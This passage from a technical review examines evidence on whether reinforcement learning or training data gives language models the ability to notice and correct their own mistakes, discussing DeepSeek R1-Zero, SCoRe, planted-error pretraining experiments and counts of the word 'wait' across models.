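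Training on the third solution raises the probability of "Wait," just after 102, and training on the fourth lowers it equally, so the direct effects cancel. The probability of carrying on with 102 only falls. Since the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, this makes the alternatives more likely, including "Wait,". The correct recalculation also becomes more likely and the incorrect one less likely. Over many problems, the model should check more often after errors and get better at checking. It should also learn some restraint, since it loses the reward whenever it abandons a right answer.

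The same reward also makes the model less likely to write 102 in the first place, because that number appears in two losing solutions and only one winning one. Some of the improvement will therefore come from better first attempts, which leave fewer errors to correct.

The argument also depends on the model sometimes producing the third solution. If none of its samples correct the 102, there is no correction to reward. A long training run makes rare corrections more likely to appear. DeepSeek's run sampled 16 solutions to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions. A type of correction that appears once in 100,000 solutions would appear about 53 times, though that might be too few to have much effect.

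### What DeepSeek reported about R1-Zero

The best-known evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which also appeared in *Nature*. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying zero-RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. It prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded correct answers and the right format, not the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model, partly because people often leave out their checking, so they skipped supervised fine-tuning.

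Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. The solutions also grew steadily longer. The researchers report that the model came to reflect more and explore alternative approaches, and that its use of "wait" suddenly increased. They call this an "aha moment", after a solution in which the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

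The rise in accuracy is very large, but the count of "wait" doesn't show how many wrong answers became right. The famous example doesn't show a correction either. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. Before the "aha moment", the model squares twice and correctly reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Afterwards it goes back to the original equation and squares it again. The paper prints only part of the solution, so the missing lines may contain an error, but the printed lines do not.

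The suddenness of the change is also weak evidence that the model discovered something. At step 8,200 the developers raised the maximum solution length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and solution length jumped. A change in settings can cause such a jump.

Word counts can also miss real corrections. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication in which the model showed complex self-correction without adopting the "aha" tone.

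### Why imitating corrections was not enough

Before R1-Zero, Kumar and colleagues (2024) introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach correction, after finding that supervised fine-tuning on examples of corrections did not work well. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarize the problem as a mismatch, because fine-tuning shows a model how to correct others' mistakes but the model then has to correct its own.

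Suppose the examples all correct slips in multiplication. A model that imitates them will learn to fix such slips, but its own errors may mostly come from misreading the question. Training on the model's own earlier mistakes doesn't fully solve this, because fine-tuning changes which mistakes it makes. This mismatch may explain why the attempt in section 2 to teach correction with artificial errors failed.

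SCoRe instead has the model answer a question, asks it to try again, and trains it on the attempts it has just produced. The model could earn the reward without learning to correct itself, by improving its first answer and then repeating it, so SCoRe trains in two stages. The first rewards a better second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The second rewards both answers, with a bonus for correcting a wrong first answer.

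SCoRe is good evidence that reward can train self-correction, but weaker evidence for DeepSeek's claim. SCoRe directly rewards improvement and always prompts the model for a second attempt, so the model does not have to decide whether to check its first. R1-Zero had to learn when to check and how to correct itself from a reward for the final answer.

### Producing an answer and deciding whether to keep it

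Zhao and colleagues try to explain why a reward for the final answer might be enough. They treat a solution as a series of attempts, with a decision after each to stop or try again. The same model does both jobs, but we can analyze them separately. In the third bakery solution, the model makes an attempt (102), decides to retry, makes another attempt (112, then 67) and decides to stop. The probability of the whole solution is a product:

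P(solution) = P(first attempt) × P(retry) × P(second attempt) × P(stop)

Training takes the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum, and multiplies the whole sum by the solution's advantage. Both attempts and both decisions therefore receive the same weight of +1. Zhao and colleagues call this balanced, meaning that the reward applies equally to producing answers and judging them.

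Many training runs also include a penalty, summed over tokens, for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. If each attempt in our example had 300 tokens and each decision counted as one, the penalty would have 600 terms for the attempts and only two for the decisions. It would therefore constrain the attempts much more than the decisions. The researchers argue that supervised fine-tuning resembles the penalty without the reward. It mostly teaches the content of attempts, so the model learns to write "Let me recheck" without learning when to change its answer.

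#### The multiplication experiments

The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. They then tested each version on 100 problems of each size from 3 × 3 to 3 × 9 digits.

| Digits | Original model | Fine-tuned on solutions with reflection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 34% | 92% | 91% |
| 3 × 5 | 5% | 94% | 92% |
| 3 × 6 | 1% | 49% | 90% |
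| 3 × 7 | 4% | 4% | 72% |
| 3 × 8 | 3% | 1% | 53% |
| 3 × 9 | 1% | 0% | 34% |

Both kinds of training work well on the smaller problems, but only reinforcement learning carries over to the larger ones. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues estimated three probabilities from the models' outputs: that an attempt is right (s), that the model stops after a right attempt (c), and that it retries after a wrong one (w). If every attempt has the same chance of success, then:

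accuracy = s × c / (1 − s × (1 − c) − (1 − s) × w)

Suppose a model gets 20% of its attempts right, always keeps a right answer and retries after half of its wrong ones. Retrying raises its accuracy from 20% to 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%.

Both trained models nearly always kept right answers. After wrong answers, the one trained with reinforcement learning retried 40% to 60% of the time, even on the largest problems, while the fine-tuned model's retry rate fell almost to zero on the harder problems. This is better evidence than counting how often a model writes "wait", because it compares what the model does after right and wrong answers. Kang and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on corrections leaves the correction rate flat.

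However, Zhao and colleagues go further and attribute most of the advantage of reinforcement learning to better decisions. Their own formula implies that the decisions helped, but that most of the advantage came from being better at multiplying large numbers. On 3 × 7 problems, an accuracy of 72% and a retry rate of 40% to 60% imply that 51% to 61% of the attempts by the model trained with reinforcement learning were right. The fine-tuned model hardly ever retried, so its accuracy of 4% must be close to its success rate per attempt. Most of the 68-point gap therefore existed before either model revised anything.

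The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But the problems a model gets wrong the first time are probably harder for it than average, and its earlier mistake is still in its context when it tries again.

#### Problems with the mathematical argument

The claim about reward and penalty is less convincing than the experiments. Zhao and colleagues count an attempt as one action when they analyze the reward but as hundreds of tokens when they analyze the penalty. If we count tokens in both cases, the reward also acts on 600 attempt tokens and two decision tokens, the same imbalance as for the penalty.

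The penalty also affects the decision to retry, because a retry leads to another long attempt with its own penalty. The researchers' equations include this later penalty. The supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), similarly notes that PPO, an older algorithm, can discourage long responses because it subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. Presumably this discourages retries too.

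Zhao and colleagues assume that GRPO also subtracts the penalty from the reward, but according to DeepSeek's supplement, GRPO adds it separately to the training loss, which partly avoids this problem. The penalty also had a weight of only 0.001 in R1-Zero's training. Distinguishing between making an attempt and deciding whether to keep it is useful for measuring reflection, but the mathematics does not establish why reinforcement learning succeeds where fine-tuning fails.

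### Training a model not to stop after a wrong answer

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure the decision to stop more directly in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*. Like reinforcement learning, their method trains a model on solutions it has just written, but it replaces the reward with a teacher, which is a copy of the same model that is also given the correct solution. At every token of the solution, training moves the model's predictions toward the teacher's.

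An earlier version of this method kept the teacher fixed. Like the student, that teacher tended to stop at the end of a wrong solution. It gave stopping there a probability of about 90%, even though it had the correct solution in its context. Yin and colleagues therefore replaced the teacher with a copy of the improved student after every update, so that improvements in each could help the other.

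They tested the student, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, on a fixed set of wrong solutions to AIME problems. Over 200 training steps, the probability that it would stop at the end of a wrong solution fell from 92.6% to 26.3%. At points where a reflection began in a stored solution, the probability of its first word, such as "Wait", rose from 30.1% to 77.0%.

Accuracy improved as well:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy on four competitions | Average tokens per solution |
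|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 3,922 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.0% | 4,088 |
| GRPO | 20.3% | 3,705 |
| Fixed teacher | 30.4% | 6,009 |
| Fixed teacher, forced to write 16,384 tokens | 30.8% | 16,384 |
| Updated teacher, plus training on shorter solutions | 66.0% | 17,561 |

Greater length alone does not explain the gain, since forcing the model with the fixed teacher to write more hardly helped. The same comparison also weakens the case that reward alone creates reflection, because GRPO improved accuracy by less than one point. However, Yin and colleagues evaluated checkpoints only up to step 200, so a run as long as R1-Zero's might have done much better.

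The large improvement also has a simpler explanation. Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes long chains of thought, and it already scored 62.1% in that mode before Yin and colleagues trained it. They trained and tested it with this mode off, so their method probably taught the model to apply an ability its developers had already trained for thinking mode when that mode is off. The 4B model shows the same pattern, scoring 61.9% after training compared with 60.0% in its original thinking mode.

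Like Li's detection test in section 1, the stopping test used only wrong solutions, so the model may just have become less likely to stop in general.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or amplifies them

The main reply to DeepSeek is that its base model already reflected. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, tested with R1-Zero's prompt on 500 competition problems from MATH, produced a fair number of self-reflections, with phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

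DeepSeek's supplement suggests that the base model could have picked this up from its pretraining data. Some of the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although the company did not deliberately add synthetic data. DeepSeek also says that the large amount of mathematics and code in the data exposed the model to a significant volume of reasoning traces.

The strongest sign that reinforcement learning amplifies existing reflection is how little training data it can take. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on a single problem, the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" became more common in its answers to other problems. The base model already reflected on some of these problems. One training problem could easily strengthen an existing habit, but it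 is hard to see how it could teach a general skill from nothing. With about 1,200 training problems instead, reflection became slightly less common, so more reinforcement learning data does not always increase reflection.

#### Zero-RL on a trillion parameters

In *Ring-Zero*, the largest recent test, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to two base models from Ant Group, with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The larger model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one scored 71.7% even after 5,200 steps.

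Tang and colleagues report that the larger model spontaneously began to verify its own work, whereas the smaller one needed an extra, hand-designed reward to do so. If that is right, size affects what a simple reward can bring out. But they give only examples of self-verification, without counts. In their main example, the model calculates the volume of liquid in a tank, compares the result with a known formula and confirms it. The answer was already right, so this is checking, not self-correction. Kou and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues also don't report how often the base model wrote reflection markers before training. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much reinforcement learning added.

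Some of the model's phrases, such as "might have a brain fart" and "wing it", clearly came from outside its reinforcement learning. A reward for correct mathematics would not favor such wording, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the model learned it from internet forums during pretraining.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by measuring pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 sampled solutions is right. It rose early in training and then leveled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. They conclude that the model first discovers new ways to reason and then refines them.

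The early rise does not require a new ability, however. Suppose a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, which gives a pass@1024 of about 64%. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, pass@1024 rises to almost 100%, although the model could already solve the problem. Tang and colleagues themselves describe the early phase as unlocking dormant reasoning and write that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond what pretraining supplied.

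Other research mostly favors amplification. Kou and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning narrowed the range of a base model's answers, strengthened existing behaviors even when the rewards were spurious, or produced results that cleverer sampling from the base model could match. They also cite work suggesting that very long training may extend the set of problems a model can solve.

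Whether reinforcement learning adds reflection or amplifies what was already there can matter less than it seems. A model that corrects itself once in a thousand solutions is of little use to someone who wants one reliable answer, and training it to do so whenever necessary would be a real achievement. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that reinforcement learning created R1-Zero's ability to reflect.

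### Whether reinforcement learning needs some reflection to start with

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, then a model that almost never reflects should gain little from it. Essential AI's idea of a threshold, from section 2, implies something similar. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

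Both models played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They started with similarly low accuracy and received the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

The researchers looked for four behaviors in the models' solutions: checking results, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Greater size did not fully make up for this difference, since even Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

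#### Priming with wrong answers

To test whether the behaviors caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first primed the models by fine-tuning them on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed the behaviors. With this priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance under reinforcement learning. Priming Llama with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30% to 35%, so the improvement did not come from the extra length.

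Llama improved just as much after priming with solutions that showed the right behaviors but reached wrong answers as it did after priming with correct solutions. Since the wrong solutions couldn't supply right answers, they probably helped by making the model try things, check them and change course. This gave reinforcement learning behaviors to select from. When the examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

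This is strong causal evidence, but Countdown is an unusually favorable test. A natural way to play is to try a combination, see that it misses the target and try another, so a model that never backtracks is at a severe disadvantage. Backtracking here also differs from correcting a mistake, because 8 × 35 = 280 is correct arithmetic even if 280 is too high. Later in training, Qwen often stopped commenting on its failed attempts and moved on to the next one. A count of reflective phrases would have shown a decline in reflection, although the model was still searching.

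#### Reflection has to pay

Reinforcement learning may also reward reflection only when the model checks its steps accurately enough. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) tests this in very small models by controlling how often the checker rejects correct steps. GRPO raised the share of steps with reflection to 59.8% when the checker rejected 10% of correct steps, but cut it to zero when the checker rejected 40%. At the higher rate, checking did more harm than good, so training eliminated reflection, as the formula for repair and damage in section 1 would lead us to expect.

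In the same study, GRPO did little to encourage reflection in a model with 1 million parameters but greatly encouraged it in models with 4 million and 16 million, a difference the researchers attribute to better exploration. These models are all tiny, so any size threshold for reflection in such simple tasks is far below the size of a normal language model.

The difficulty of the training problems matters too. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of zero-RL on a range of base models, found that training fails when the problems are too hard for the base model to explore. One reason is that under GRPO's formula, if all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average, so no solution has an advantage and the model learns nothing about how to solve it.

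In other experiments, reward preserved reflection where it was useful. When *REA-RL* (2025) added a reward for shorter answers, reflective words became much rarer on easy problems but remained on hard ones, where the model needed them to get the answer right. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on different sets of puzzles. For the same amount of text, one set of logic puzzles produced 58% more reflective words than another. Reflective words increased less when they added visual pattern puzzles to a mix of mathematics and logic. They counted words, not corrections, but the results suggest that the choice of problems affects how much reflection appears.

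#### Changing the data before reinforcement learning

Priming on Countdown solutions might teach a model only how to play Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also gave Llama broader training before reinforcement learning, as a developer might in mid-training. They began with OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. They selected one set of pages that contained the four behaviors and another that mostly lacked them. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers to give them the same format.

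Each set contained 8.3 million tokens. Under reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama improved about as much as Qwen after training on the pages with the behaviors, but only a little after training on the other pages. Both sets contained the same amount of mathematics in the same format, so the behaviors are the most likely cause of the difference.

The amount of data is small compared with the pretraining of Olmo 3, which used about 700,000 times as many tokens. If there is a threshold, a model can cross it with very little of the right text. The researchers compared only two extremes, so the experiment does not show whether there is a threshold or where it is. They would need to mix the two sets in different proportions to see whether the benefit of reinforcement learning appears suddenly or grows steadily.

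*Ring-Zero* makes a similar comparison at a much larger scale. The 104-billion-parameter model reached 71.2% on AIME 2024 with zero-RL, but 86.2% when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned its base model on solutions from the trillion-parameter model. The base model was evidently capable of much better reasoning than it had learned through trial and error. Even in long runs, reward does not reliably make up for missing examples. Kou and colleagues found 18 zero-RL runs in which the models never learned to write "wait".

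## The case that training data supplies reflection

A language model learns to predict the text it trains on. If that text includes solutions in which the writer makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it, the model should learn to write such solutions too. On this view, reflection depends mainly on the training data, and reinforcement learning works with what the model has already learned from it. The view predicts that reflective language will appear when developers add text that contains it and rarely otherwise, which is easy to check.

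### Tracing "wait" through training

Kou and colleagues checked this for the word "wait". They collected 120 released or final models, along with intermediate checkpoints for some of them. They gave the models problems from MATH-500, sampled two to eight solutions to each problem, and counted every spelling of the word. They treated "wait" as nearly absent if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens.

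The clearest case is the 7B version of Olmo 3. At the end of the main stage of pretraining, it wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, the rate was 4.03, about a hundred times as high. Since mid-training added so little compute (section 1), the new data is the more likely cause. According to *Olmo 3*, the mid-training mix included existing datasets of reasoning traces, as well as mathematics and programming problems that the developers had expanded with notes on common pitfalls and ways to verify an answer.

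However, the checkpoint before mid-training solved only 0.1% of the problems, compared with 35.7% afterwards. A model that hardly ever produces a proper solution has little to reconsider, so part of the jump may come from learning to write solutions at all. A panel of annotators judged 2 of 27 occurrences of "wait" to be reflective before mid-training and 15 of 27 afterwards. If that sample is typical, the mid-trained model wrote about 2.2 reflective "waits" per 1,000 tokens.

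Other models show the same pattern:

| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base model that lacks it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning, from a base model that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

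The only exception in the second row is OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which uses "but" more often (section 1). Two base models whose developers put reasoning data into pretraining, MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, write "wait" more than four times per 1,000 tokens before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

These comparisons are observational. The models differ in their training recipes as well as their data, and the counts link the word to a stage of training but not to particular documents. A direct test would remove the reasoning traces from Olmo 3's mid-training data and repeat the run.

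### High accuracy without the word

The zero-RL runs are a serious problem for the claim that reward creates reflective language. Median accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 42.9 points across the 18 runs, but the rate of "wait" stayed below 0.05 in 17 of them. Kou and colleagues excluded runs whose published accuracy they could not reproduce, a rule they added after seeing some results. The exclusion hardly matters, since the rate stayed below 0.05 in 22 of 23 runs when those are included.

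Open-Reasoner-Zero and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are both built on Qwen2.5-32B, but they differ in how often they write "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained with zero-RL, wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens and scored 91.4%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces, wrote it about once every 300 tokens and scored 89.5%. The word evidently came from the traces, and a model can be accurate without it.

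The phrases "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" were also virtually absent in the researchers' own zero-RL runs starting from Qwen2.5-Math, so the models had not simply switched to another reflective phrase. The results show that zero-RL rarely creates reflective language, but it may still create the ability to reflect, because word counts miss corrections that a model doesn't announce.

#### The exception

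Reinforcement learning did increase the use of "wait" in one run, General-Reasoner. Its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, more than 100 times as high but still far below the median for models fine-tuned on traces. Most uses were self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine."

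The same recipe on the 14B model left the rate at 0.04. The researchers' own run from the 4B base ended at 0.03 after briefly reaching 0.08. They suspect the word was latent in the base model because Qwen's developers increased the share of reasoning and synthetic data during pretraining.

That is plausible, but it weakens their argument elsewhere. If a word that appears once in 434,190 tokens can be latent, then a base model that seems to lack a word may also have learned it from data. It is then hard to say what would count as reinforcement learning creating a marker. The case fits quite well with the account in section 3, in which reward amplifies a behavior the model already produces very occasionally.

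#### Planting the word

Kou and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,", and predicted that reinforcement learning would then make the word more common. After fine-tuning, the model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, it didn't write the word once in about 3.1 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

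The average solution also shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's solutions had reached the length limit and earned no reward, so training might have removed "wait" merely by favoring short solutions. But the word disappeared just as thoroughly when the researchers raised the limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens.

The planted "Wait," probably did nothing useful, since the solutions were already correct and the researchers could replace it with "Next," without changing anything else. Keeping it therefore earned no extra reward. The result shows that supplying a reflective word is not enough to make it last through reinforcement learning, though not that reinforcement learning eliminates real corrections.

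### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited marker

Reinforcement learning can make "wait" much more common when the base model already writes it. In Olmo 3's own zero-RL run, the rate rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0, then fell to 12.4. The increase also depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their version of GRPO, without a penalty for drifting from the original model. After 400 steps, the rate had fallen to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the Olmo run it had risen to 1.58 times its starting value by the same point.

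To find out whether the extra markers meant anything, they used the injected-error test from section 1, where sensitivity, d′, is the z value of the hit rate minus that of the false-alarm rate. A second measure, the criterion c, describes how readily the model writes a marker in general:

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Suppose one model writes a marker after 50 of 100 errors and 16 of 100 correct steps, and another does so after 84 errors and 50 correct steps. The z values of 16%, 50% and 84% are about −1, 0 and 1. Both models therefore have a d′ of 1, but c is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The second model catches more errors only because it writes markers more often after errors and correct steps alike.

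In the Olmo 3 run, both measures changed:

| Measure | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Any reflection marker: d′ | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Any reflection marker: c | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| Any reflection marker after a correct step | 34.7% | 37.8% |
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after a correct step | 19.9% | 25.4% |

The model wrote markers more often and got better at placing them after errors, although the researchers had predicted that "wait" would lose its connection to errors as it spread. This supports a modest version of the case for reinforcement learning, in which reward improved the use of a word that came from the data.

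A small human audit gave a consistent result. The researchers estimated from labels on 60 sentences that the share of sentences that revise something rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% late in the run. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 36.0%.

Even after this improvement, most "waits" may follow correct steps, because most steps are correct. If one step in 20 contains an error, the rates in the table imply that about 11% of the base model's "waits" follow an error, and about 13% after reinforcement learning. The test stops at the marker, so it doesn't show whether the model then fixed the error.

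The improvement was inconsistent when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning. In a 7B Olmo model, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02, but in a 32B Olmo model it fell from 0.97 to 0.86. Each figure comes from a single training run, so another run might give different results.

### A controlled experiment with planted mistakes

Showing that training data causes reflection requires changing only the data. Ye, Xu and colleagues did this in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) by pretraining small models from scratch on computer-generated mathematics problems.

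Each problem describes how a set of quantities depend on one another and asks for one of them. The arithmetic is easy by design, so the hard part is finding an order in which the quantities can be calculated. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity too soon. In a bakery problem, for instance, a model might start calculating the income from rolls before it has calculated the number of rolls.

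The researchers built this mistake into the training data. Before each correct step of a solution, a program inserted, with a fixed probability, a false start followed by a special symbol meaning "go back". When that probability was 50%, about half the steps had at least one false start. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so training data with more mistakes contained fewer problems.

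The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations (up to 21 in a harder version) and then tested on longer ones. The last column below shows how models trained on up to 15 operations did on problems with 23.

| Rate of false starts in training | Average accuracy, all tests | Accuracy with 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 81.7% |
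| 20% | 96.2% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 94.5% |

The model made few mistakes even though its training text contained many. With a mistake rate of 20%, the correct step was still the most likely one at every point, and the trained model went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average. Training it to predict only the correct text, and not the false starts, made little difference.

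#### Detecting a mistake was the easy part

Models trained only on correct solutions could already detect many false starts. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier on such a model's internal activations, and it predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. Just after the model had made a false start, the classifier recognized the problem only about 60% of the time.

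The researchers made the model retry whenever the classifier detected a mistake. On one set of problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy from 78% to only about 80%, while pretraining on false starts raised it to as much as 95%. Training on correct solutions alone taught the model a good deal about detecting this kind of mistake, but not how to recover from it.

#### Whether corrections can come later

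The researchers then tried to add the skill by fine-tuning a model pretrained on correct solutions. They first used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. With a false-start rate of 20%, average accuracy ended between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, so even the best result was only slightly above the original 91.8%. Training all the weights raised accuracy to 96.9%, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining.

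Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should include mistakes and corrections in pretraining. Their results support a weaker claim, since the model also learned to correct mistakes later, when they trained all its weights on enough data. Mid-training also continues pretraining on new data, so it could plausibly teach the same skill, although it is usually far shorter.

#### Fake mistakes also help

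Real solutions rarely come with labeled mistakes, so *Physics of Language Models* tested a substitute that was easier to produce. The researchers copied the start of a later step into an earlier position and marked it as a mistake, without checking whether it was one. The paper's conference slide gives an accuracy of 91% with fake mistakes, compared with 94% with real ones and 78% with none. But when the rate of fake mistakes was 50%, average accuracy fell to 74.6%, below that of the model trained without mistakes.

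The success of fake mistakes suggests that some of the benefit comes from learning a better order of steps, since there may have been nothing to correct. The real mistakes were also unusually easy to fix. The model went back before it had calculated anything, so it had no wrong number to build on, such as the 102 in section 1's bakery problem.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that *Physics of Language Models* tested the method only on small models, with 124 million parameters.

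### Mixed results from later experiments

*RetrySQL* (2025) extends the same kind of training data to writing database queries. Other researchers have tried to teach already pretrained models to correct themselves, with less success.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* trained models with 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by an admission and a correction. In multiplication, more than 95% of the models' own mistakes also appeared among 10,000 artificial ones.

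Even so, the skill did not carry over to natural errors (section 2). On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognized 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it recognized 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes flagged a mistake and then repeated it.

It is unclear why these results are so much worse than those of Ye and colleagues. Fine-tuning may come too late, or correcting a wrong calculation may be harder than abandoning a false start. Natural errors may also be harder to spot because the model makes them when it is already confused, whereas a program can insert the same error into an otherwise straightforward solution. Some diffusion models train on their own errors, which should reduce this mismatch (section 8).

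*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which a teacher with access to the solution corrected a model's errors. The researchers kept only the corrections that a checker had verified, then replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the model's usual training updates with fine-tuning on these corrections.

The more corrections the model trained on, the better it predicted new ones. But after 48 updates, all three versions recovered from errors less often than the version with the usual training. The run was very short, so more training might help. Still, a model can evidently learn to predict corrections without learning to produce them after its own errors.

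Training on mistakes without corrections does not give the same benefit. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on mixtures of sound and flawed solutions. The model's accuracy fell steadily once more than a quarter of the solutions were flawed. Ye's models improved even when half the steps had mistakes, probably because each mistake came with its correction.

### Errors that models correct only in a user's text

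Training data might also teach a model not to correct itself. Tsui calls the gap between correcting a user's errors and correcting the model's own, described in section 1, the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own answer ÷ accuracy with the same error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but only 20 of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The 64.5% average in section 1 uses this measure.

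The tests used trivial questions (such as which letter comes after A), GSM8K problems with planted errors, and solutions containing real mistakes by another model. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

| Test | Error in user's message | Error in own answer | Error in own answer, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
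| Genuine model errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% across the three tests. Adding "Wait" raised its average to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it scored with thinking mode on.

Tsui blames the data used for supervised fine-tuning. People prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely show an assistant making a mistake and correcting it. In several common datasets, the median example contains no correction markers. In two datasets of solutions written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 markers. These counts overstate the difference, because reasoning traces are much longer and the list of markers includes ordinary words such as "but" and "however".

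OLMo 2 fits this explanation. Kou and colleagues found that its 7B base model wrote "wait" 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and that the word almost vanished after supervised fine-tuning.

#### Repairing the blind spot with reasoning traces

To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. The model also improved on mathematics problems, even though more than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, so it seems to have learned a general habit of checking.

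Part of the reduction in the blind spot comes from lower accuracy when the error is in the user's message. On GSM8K, accuracy with the error in the model's own answer rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. If accuracy on errors in the user's message had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have fallen from 97% to 44% instead of the reported 35%.

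The experiment shows that reasoning traces can reduce the blind spot. It doesn't prove that a lack of traces caused the blind spot, because a treatment can work without reversing the original cause.

Tsui used LoRA, which had failed in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. The results differed probably because Llama was pretrained on a huge amount of ordinary text, which must have contained many corrections, while the training data for Ye's models had contained none. A few thousand examples may be enough to bring out an ability that pretraining has already supplied, but not to create it.

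### Whether data explains growth with compute

Essential AI found that recovery from planted errors rises with pretraining compute, while Kou and colleagues found that "wait" appears suddenly in Olmo 3. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Essential AI supplied the word, whereas Kou and colleagues checked whether a model would write it unprompted. A pretrained model could have much of the ability to correct its errors but rarely use it.

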